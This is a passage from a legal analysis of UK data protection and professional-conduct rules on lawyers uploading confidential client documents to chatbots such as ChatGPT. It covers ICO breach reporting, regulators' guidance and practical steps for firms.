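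The ICO reads the definition more broadly. Its guide for organisations, *Personal data breaches*, lists "deliberate or accidental action" by a controller among its examples. *What is a data breach?*, written for the public, also covers breaches that an organisation causes intentionally or through recklessness. There is a decent legal argument for this reading, because Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, and a firm that allows asylum files into a consumer account it has never vetted has arguably failed to take them.

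The paralegal's upload is very probably a personal data breach, and Mohammed's arguably is too. The ICO's guidance is not law, and the guide for organisations is under review because of the 2025 Act. But a firm that relies on the narrower reading risks being investigated by a regulator that disagrees with it.

The reporting rules apply only if the upload counts as a personal data breach, since a controller has no general duty to report its own unlawful processing. Even if it does not, the Information Commissioner can fine the firm for breaking the basic principles of UK GDPR. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, about twice the maximum for failing to report a breach. Clients can also claim compensation in either case. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal held that police officers could sue an administrator for posting their pension statements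 to old addresses, without proving that anyone had opened the envelopes. After that decision, a firm would find it difficult to defend an upload just by saying that nobody at OpenAI had read it.

### When a firm must report

If an upload is a personal data breach, what the firm must do depends on the risk to the people in the document.

| Risk to people's rights and freedoms | Keep a record | Report to the ICO | Tell the people affected |
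|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlikely** | Yes | No | No |
| **More than unlikely, but not high** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Likely to be high** | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies |

Under Article 33, the firm must report without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The 72 hours include nights and weekends. The report must describe what happened, the likely consequences and what the firm is doing about them, with approximate numbers of people and records affected where possible. If the firm does not yet have all the details, it can send the rest later. If it reports after 72 hours, it must give reasons for the delay.

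Under Article 34, the firm must explain the breach to the people affected in clear and plain language, which for many asylum seekers would mean using an interpreter. It need not tell them if encryption has made the data unreadable to outsiders, but this exception does not cover a letter put into ChatGPT, because OpenAI decrypts the letter when it arrives. The firm is also exempt if it has since removed the high risk. A third exception applies if telling each person would take disproportionate effort, but the firm must then make a public announcement or something similar. A firm could rarely rely on this exception for its own clients, since it has their addresses.

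Even when the firm does not have to report a breach, Article 33(5) requires it to record the facts, the effects and what it did to put things right. The ICO also expects the firm to record why it decided not to report.

UK GDPR does not require a report in every case, so the judges' "in any event" in paragraph 60 goes further than the statute. Paragraph 60 covers any confidential document, but UK GDPR protects only information about living people. A formula for a new paint, for example, can be confidential but contain no personal data. Even if a document does contain personal data, the firm does not have to report to the ICO if there was no personal data breach or if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The advice in paragraph 21 to consult the ICO fits the law much better.

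A firm may report a breach even when it doesn't have to, and the consequences can be mild. The ICO (2026) wrote to Barnton Parish Council in January about a breach the council had reported the previous October. It closed the case with general advice on training and procedures, and mentioned that it deals with thousands of reports a year. UK GDPR leaves the firm to decide first whether an upload is serious or trivial, though the judges may have thought it best to let the ICO do that.

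When Mohammed told the panel whom he would inform, he did not mention the ICO, the only regulator to which UK GDPR might have required him to report. He had known about the uploads since he made them, but had only recently understood what they meant in law. If knowing the facts is enough to start the 72-hour reporting period, the deadline had probably passed before the hearing.

### Two uploads

Suppose a trainee writes to a client that his appointment about renewing a shop lease has moved to Thursday. Against the firm's rules, she pastes the email into a temporary chat on her personal ChatGPT account and asks for a politer version. This is probably a personal data breach. But anyone who saw the chat would learn only that a named man is renewing a lease, and because the chat is temporary, OpenAI will not train on it or normally keep it for long. The firm should record the breach and speak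 to the trainee, but it need not report anything. The ICO similarly says organisations would not normally need to report the loss of a staff telephone list. Under paragraph 60, however, the firm would still have to report the trainee's breach to the ICO.

The second upload is a Home Office letter refusing asylum to a gay man from Uganda. His solicitor uploads it to a personal ChatGPT account with model training turned on, then sends him the summary through a public link. A colleague finds the chat in a Google search at four o'clock on a Friday. The letter names the client and his partner, who still lives in Kampala. If anyone there reads it, the partner could face violence or prison.

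The risk is high. The firm has until four o'clock on Monday to report to the ICO, but it should disable the link, ask Google to remove the result and tell the client before then. The partner is also entitled to be told, even though he has never been to Britain. A careless phone call or email could expose him further, so the firm should work out with the client how to reach him safely.

Without the link, the case would look more like Mohammed's. The possible harm to the client and his partner would be just as serious, but much less likely. In a slightly reassuring example from the ICO's guide, a medical professional sends the wrong records to another, who reports the mistake at once and deletes them securely. The ICO considers a risk to the patient unlikely in that case.

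A firm might not get the same assurance from OpenAI. In autumn 2025 the Dutch city of Eindhoven found that its staff had uploaded personal data to public AI websites, including documents about young people in care. Illingworth recounts in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* that the council reported this to the Dutch regulator and banned the sites. By June 2026 the Dutch broadcaster NOS put the total at more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The council had requested deletion, but OpenAI had not confirmed to it that the files were gone.

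A solicitor who uploads a whole refusal letter to a personal account would therefore find it hard to show that a risk was unlikely, and should normally report the upload to the ICO. It is less clear whether Article 34 also requires the solicitor to tell the client, which depends on the account's settings and what the letter contains. The judges' advice to involve the ICO was right for letters like Mohammed's but is too broad for the trainee's email.

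### What the ICO has done

The ICO has warned organisations about generative AI since 2023. Brodies' *ICO publishes guidance on use of ChatGPT and other generative AI systems* describes a blog post from that spring reminding developers and users of their duties. Later that year, The Independent's *Protect personal data when introducing AI, privacy watchdog warns businesses* quoted the ICO's Stephen Almond as saying it would check whether businesses had dealt with privacy risks before introducing the technology. As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have fined any organisation because staff put personal data into a chatbot.

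The ICO's most recent work on AI has concentrated on the companies that make it. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the developers will explain more clearly how they train on personal data and make it easier for people to exercise their rights. The ICO accepts that it has not solved the problem of removing someone's details from a model already trained on them, which an asylum seeker would face if their letter had been used in training. The ICO also asked for evidence on AI agents, and Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for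 poor compliance".

The ICO has sanctions besides fines. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to an outside platform called Auror. A small firm that reported one ChatGPT upload would probably get advice or, at worst, a reprimand.

DPP Law, which works on criminal cases, sexual offences and claims against the police, is the best recent example of what can lead to a fine for a law firm. In June 2022 hackers got in through an old administrator account that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. According to the ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025), they took more than 32 gigabytes of data. The firm found out only when the National Crime Agency told it that client information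 was on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. DPP had not thought that losing access to its files counted as a personal data breach, and it reported the attack 43 days after becoming aware of it.

DPP lost its appeal against the fine in November 2026. *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach* (Rose, 2026) reports that 682 clients were affected. The First-tier Tribunal found the firm negligent in its security and in reporting late. It did not accept that being small or relying on specialist suppliers excused the failures, and it thought the fine should be large enough to make other firms examine the same risks.

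DPP's £60,000 penalty is a poor guide to the penalty for one upload to ChatGPT, because criminals broke into DPP's network and published the files, whereas a solicitor who uses ChatGPT chooses to send a document to a company that normally keeps it private. But the tribunal's reasoning about suppliers would apply to a firm that let its staff put asylum files into personal ChatGPT accounts and assumed that OpenAI would keep them safe. The tribunal also held DPP responsible for reporting the breach late, even though the firm had misunderstood what counted as a breach, which is a warning to anyone in Mohammed's position.

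## How regulators responded and what lawyers must now do

The ICO can fine a law firm, but a solicitor's right to practise depends on the SRA. The SRA published its warning notice on the misuse of AI on 17 August 2026, six months after UKUT 81. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. Some investigations were still open, and the issues included false citations, poor supervision and confidentiality. We can't tell from the published figure how common uploads of confidential documents are, because it doesn't separate them from false citations.

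### The SRA's warning notice

The SRA writes that it has seen lawyers enter confidential client information into public AI tools. It quotes paragraph 21 of UKUT 81 but stops at the words "in the public domain", before the judges' conclusions about confidentiality and privilege. The judges said without qualification that such an upload breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. The SRA's own view is more cautious. It says an upload "will likely breach" confidentiality and that privilege "may be permanently waived" as a result.

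The SRA goes further than the tribunal on whether lost privilege can be recovered. The judges did not say that the loss was permanent, but the SRA warns that privilege may be impossible to recover and calls the consequences "irreparable". This is hard to reconcile with *Forsters*, in which the High Court made an opponent return most of a couple's privileged file. UKUT 81 is the only decision on privilege that the SRA cites. Solicitors should take the warning seriously as a reason to be careful, but only a court or tribunal, not the SRA, can decide whether the Home Office may read a client's email.

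The SRA is more careful than the judges about which tools are safe. It does not name Copilot or any other product, and it warns that paying for a tool is not enough, because the provider's terms, the settings and the way the system works determine what happens to a document. It expects firms to enter client information only if:

- contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect its confidentiality
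- it stays in a secure environment
- unauthorised third parties cannot get access to it
- the provider does not train AI models on it, unless this is explicitly authorised and appropriate
- the provider keeps it no longer than necessary.

Two of these conditions are ambiguous. The SRA does not say who must authorise training, but since the confidential information is the client's, it is presumably the client. It also does not say whether a provider's own staff count as unauthorised. If they did, hardly any product would qualify, so the contract can presumably authorise particular people to read a document for particular purposes.

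A solicitor who uploads a client's letter without permission breaches the duty of confidentiality in paragraph 6.3 of the code, as was already the case before the warning notice. But the SRA will take the notice into account when it uses its powers, and anyone who fails to have proper regard to it risks disciplinary action. In practice, the notice mainly makes it harder to plead ignorance. Mohammed told the Upper Tribunal that he had understood the risks of AI only after it wrote to him in September 2025, an explanation that would be much harder for a solicitor to give for doing the same thing a year later.

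### Barristers, the Law Society and immigration advisers

Barristers had detailed advice three months earlier. The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026), in force since 18 May, treats any use of an AI tool, even for administration, as outsourcing. A barrister therefore needs terms that protect confidentiality and require the provider to handle personal data as the barrister instructs. The Board thinks free public tools are unlikely to offer such terms and are usually too risky for anything connected with a particular client.

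The Board asks barristers to assess the kind of work, the task and the tool together. Mohammed's emails show why considering the task alone is not enough. Improving the wording of an email is close to the "minor text edits" that the Board considers low risk, but work for vulnerable clients is high risk, and so is using a general-purpose chatbot without adequate data protection.

Barristers also face a risk that most solicitors don't, because members of the same chambers often act against each other. If they share a custom AI assistant, one of them might be able to see or infer what another has entered. Even a system closed to outsiders can therefore leak a client's information to the opposing barrister.

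The Board quotes UKUT 81 on privilege in a footnote. In the main text, it refers only to "potential risks" and accepts that the courts decide such matters. It also tells barristers to consider whether clients are endangering their own privilege by using chatbots, and to advise them if so.

The Law Society represents solicitors but can't discipline them. Its guide *Generative AI*, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, tells firms not to put any confidential data into a free online service if they have no relationship with the provider beyond using it. The Society also advises against entering confidential information into generative AI in general, especially where the firm has little control over the tool. It is more open to a product that a provider builds for use entirely within the firm's own systems.

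| | SRA | Bar Standards Board | Law Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Force** | Taken into account in discipline | Explains binding rules | Advice only |
| **Client information in free public tools** | Likely to breach confidentiality | Usually too risky for any client task | Never, if it is confidential |
| **Paid and enterprise tools** | Only with suitable safeguards | Only on terms that meet the outsourcing rule | Caution, even with a contract |
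| **Telling the client** | No specific advice | Required if AI materially affects the service | Agree with the client whether and how to use AI |
| **Records** | Be able to justify decisions | Keep audit logs and prompts where appropriate | Record inputs, outputs and errors if the tool doesn't |

All three bodies hold the lawyer responsible for whatever the tool does. The Board is the strictest about everyday use and says a barrister shouldn't normally use a free chatbot even for administrative work on a client's case. The SRA gives the sternest warning about privilege.

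Immigration advisers have much less guidance. In paragraph 20 of UKUT 81, the judges suggested that the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) might wish to consider giving its advisers specific advice on AI, if it had not already done so. As of early December 2026, the IAA does not appear to have published any. It combined its main guidance into one document in July, but EIN's *New Immigration Advice Authority guidance document consolidates adviser registration information* describes sections on registration, competence and training and does not mention AI. Neither does the summary of the IAA's *IAA newsletter July 2026* (2026).

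This gap is strange because the tribunal's remark arose from work at an immigration advice firm. Mohammed is also a solicitor, so the SRA's notice applies to him. An adviser who isn't a solicitor has the IAA's general Code of Standards and UKUT 81, which recommends Copilot without specifying a version. They would still do well to follow the SRA's conditions.

### The Civil Justice Council

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has looked at the use of AI in documents that lawyers give to a court, such as pleadings, witness statements and expert reports. The terms of reference in its *Use of AI in preparing court documents* do not cover what lawyers enter into a chatbot.

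The Council's final report, published in October 2026, makes 15 recommendations, which Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* summarises. Someone giving evidence about the facts would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statement, and experts would have to disclose any such use in their reports. Lawyers would not have to declare using AI for skeleton arguments and similar documents, or name the tool. The committee that writes the civil court rules would still have to draft a practice direction to put the recommendations into effect.

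These proposals would reveal few uploads. A solicitor who pastes a client's description of a car crash into a personal ChatGPT account to improve a skeleton argument has probably breached confidentiality, but would not have to tell the court or the other side. The working group was interested in how AI affects a document, and a carefully checked skeleton argument can be accurate even if the solicitor used an unsafe tool.

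Two of the report's other recommendations may have more effect on uploads. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Council wants the regulators to explore joint guidance, and wants urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers. These people currently have nobody whose job is to warn them about uploading private papers. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, is about to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, so his cautious comments on UKUT 81 may carry more weight in future.

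### From a report to a sanction

A case can reach the SRA through a judge, a complaint or the solicitor concerned. The SRA's code requires solicitors to report promptly anything they reasonably believe could amount to a serious breach, including their own. In paragraph 21, the Upper Tribunal goes further and advises lawyers to report any upload of client letters. The trainee who pasted in an email about a lease appointment is very unlikely to have committed a serious breach, but a solicitor who uploaded a whole asylum refusal letter may well have. Solicitors who are unsure can contact the SRA's ethics helpline.

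If the SRA investigates, it will normally ask the solicitor for documents and an explanation. It can then close the case, give a warning or impose a sanction such as a rebuke or a fine. It refers the most serious cases to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, an independent body that can suspend solicitors or strike them off. Rose (2026), in *Solicitor fined £20k but avoids SDT for multiple rule breaches*, describes a case, unrelated to AI, that did not go to the tribunal. The SRA itself fined the solicitor £20,150 for several breaches, including a shortage in the account that holds clients' money.

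The best-known recent sanction involving AI was for false material. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) describes how a registered foreign lawyer used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations to defend himself in disciplinary proceedings.

Self-reporting doesn't prevent an investigation, but it can show that the lawyer takes the problem seriously. Chambers and Partners' *What are the risks of using AI for law firms* records that Pinsent Masons, a large firm, referred itself to the SRA after the invented insolvency rule in *Cork v Smith*. Mohammed reported himself over the *Horleston* citation. He said he would also tell the regulators about his uploads, but the judgment does not record whether he did.

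No disciplinary outcome for Mohammed or Rasheed appears to have been widely reported as of early December 2026. This does not mean the SRA or the IAA has cleared either of them, since investigations can take a long time and regulators may close them without publicity. No UK lawyer appears to have been disciplined solely for uploading a client's document to a chatbot. Lawyers who do so still risk discipline, but nobody yet knows what the usual penalty would be.

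The lack of penalties probably doesn't mean that uploads are rare. Legal Support Network's *New data from Access Legal* describes an April 2026 survey in which 59 per cent of solicitors, legal executives and paralegals said they had done client work with tools their firms had not approved, such as free ChatGPT. This is weak evidence because Access Legal sells software to law firms and the survey covered only 200 people, half of them firm leaders. If the percentage refers to the 100 practitioners, even a random sample could be out by about ten points either way. "Client work" might also include general legal questions with no confidential information. The company also wrongly describes UKUT 81 as having "confirmed" that such use permanently waives privilege.

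### Questions to ask before using a tool

A firm can turn the three bodies' guidance into seven questions. It can answer most of them once per product, but it has to ask the first every time.

1. **Does the tool need the client's information?** Often a general question or a standard paragraph will do. The Law Society advises firms to use fictional data when they test a tool or build a template.
2. **Which account is it, and what does the contract promise?** "Copilot" is not a sufficient answer. The firm needs a promise of confidentiality and, for personal data, the data processing terms that UK GDPR requires.
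3. **Can anyone train on the document?** Many legal products run on another company's model, so the firm should ask about that company as well. The Law Society warns that file names and authors' names may reach it too.
4. **Who can read it?** This includes the provider's staff and subcontractors, but also colleagues. A partner acting for a husband should not be able to search the chats of a former colleague's team that once advised his wife.
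5. **Where will the copies be, and for how long?** The firm should find out whether any of them leave the UK, and set the shortest suitable retention period.
6. **What has the client agreed to?** The firm should check its engagement letter. The Bar Standards Board thinks barristers will probably have to tell clients if another party will process their data.
7. **Who approved the tool, and who will check its answers?** The SRA expanded its guidance on supervision in June 2026 to cover AI, according to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*. A supervisor can't check work properly without knowing that a trainee used AI to produce it.

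The SRA wants providers to keep client information no longer than necessary, while the Bar Standards Board wants barristers to keep suitable logs of their prompts and the responses. These aims are in tension, but a firm can meet both by saving the important exchanges in the client's own file and having the provider's copy deleted sooner. It should assume that a judge may read those exchanges, as Judge Mullen did in *Cork v Smith*.

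A firm should also write down its answers, because the SRA expects solicitors to be able to justify their decisions. Half a page for each product would probably be enough, dated so that somebody checks the terms again.

### What to do after a mistaken upload

Suppose a paralegal at a family law firm realises on Tuesday morning that she pasted a client's draft witness statement into her personal ChatGPT account the night before. The firm had told staff not to do this. A sensible order of steps would be:

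1. She tells the firm's compliance officer immediately. If this is a reportable data breach, the firm may have only 72 hours to tell the ICO.
2. They save a copy of the chat in the firm's own system, and note the time of the upload, the type of account, the training setting and whether she shared a link. If there is a public link, they disable it before doing anything else.
3. She turns off training and deletes the chat, along with any file that ChatGPT saved separately. The firm asks OpenAI to confirm the deletion.
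4. The compliance officer decides whether to report the upload to the ICO and, as a separate matter, to the SRA. He records his reasons even if he decides against both.
5. The firm tells the client what happened. Solicitors must be open with clients when things go wrong, and if she might have a claim against the firm, it should suggest that she get independent advice.
6. The firm tells its insurer, and checks whether anyone else has been doing the same thing.

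The order of the second and third steps matters because if a frightened paralegal deleted everything at once, the firm would have trouble showing the ICO what was in the chat, or showing a judge that nobody outside OpenAI could open it.

The firm's letter should tell the client that she may still be able to claim privilege in the statement, but that the Upper Tribunal has expressed a different view. It should not copy the tribunal's language and say that privilege "has been waived", because that is probably wrong and her husband's lawyers could quote it if they ever saw the letter. To protect that claim, the firm can also tell the regulators about the upload without attaching the statement. If the husband's lawyers have obtained the text, the firm should demand its return that day and be ready to go to court.

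### The burden on small firms

Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* observes that many larger firms have their own AI systems, while many smaller ones have turned to free online tools. Strict rules on uploads therefore seem to favour larger firms, which need help least. A commercial firm can summarise its contracts with software its own specialists have vetted, but an immigration solicitor on legal aid rates has to summarise every refusal letter by hand. Her clients may wait longer for an explanation or pay more for it.

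This is a fair objection, but it doesn't justify putting asylum files into a consumer account. A small firm's client has the same right to confidentiality as a bank does, and often much more to fear from a leak. When DPP Law appealed against its data protection fine, the First-tier Tribunal did not accept the firm's size as an excuse.

The rules require suitable terms and settings, not expensive legal software. A small firm can get many of the important ones with an ordinary business account for ChatGPT or Copilot, which providers sell by the user. The Law Society suggests that small firms with similar needs join up to choose and buy tools. In March 2026 it also published a guide to buying technology, with templates that firms can download (Law Society, 2026). A solicitor who can't afford any of this can still ask a free chatbot general questions that reveal nothing about a client. Spending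 more doesn't guarantee good results. Pinsent Masons was testing its own AI program when a junior solicitor sent a court an invented rule.

The time it takes to check a product is harder to avoid. The SRA sets the standard and leaves firms to decide how to meet it. This suits a firm with an IT department, but thousands of sole practitioners each have to work out alone what OpenAI's retention terms mean. They cannot inspect the provider's systems and have little chance of negotiating a better contract.

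Certification could replace some of this work. The Bar Standards Board suggests considering whether a tool should meet the standards of the Legal Services Operational Privacy Certification Scheme, a data protection scheme for legal services. The regulators could help more directly by publishing the minimum contract terms they would accept, or by assessing the few products that most small firms use. The joint guidance that the Civil Justice Council has proposed would be an obvious place to publish the terms or assessments.
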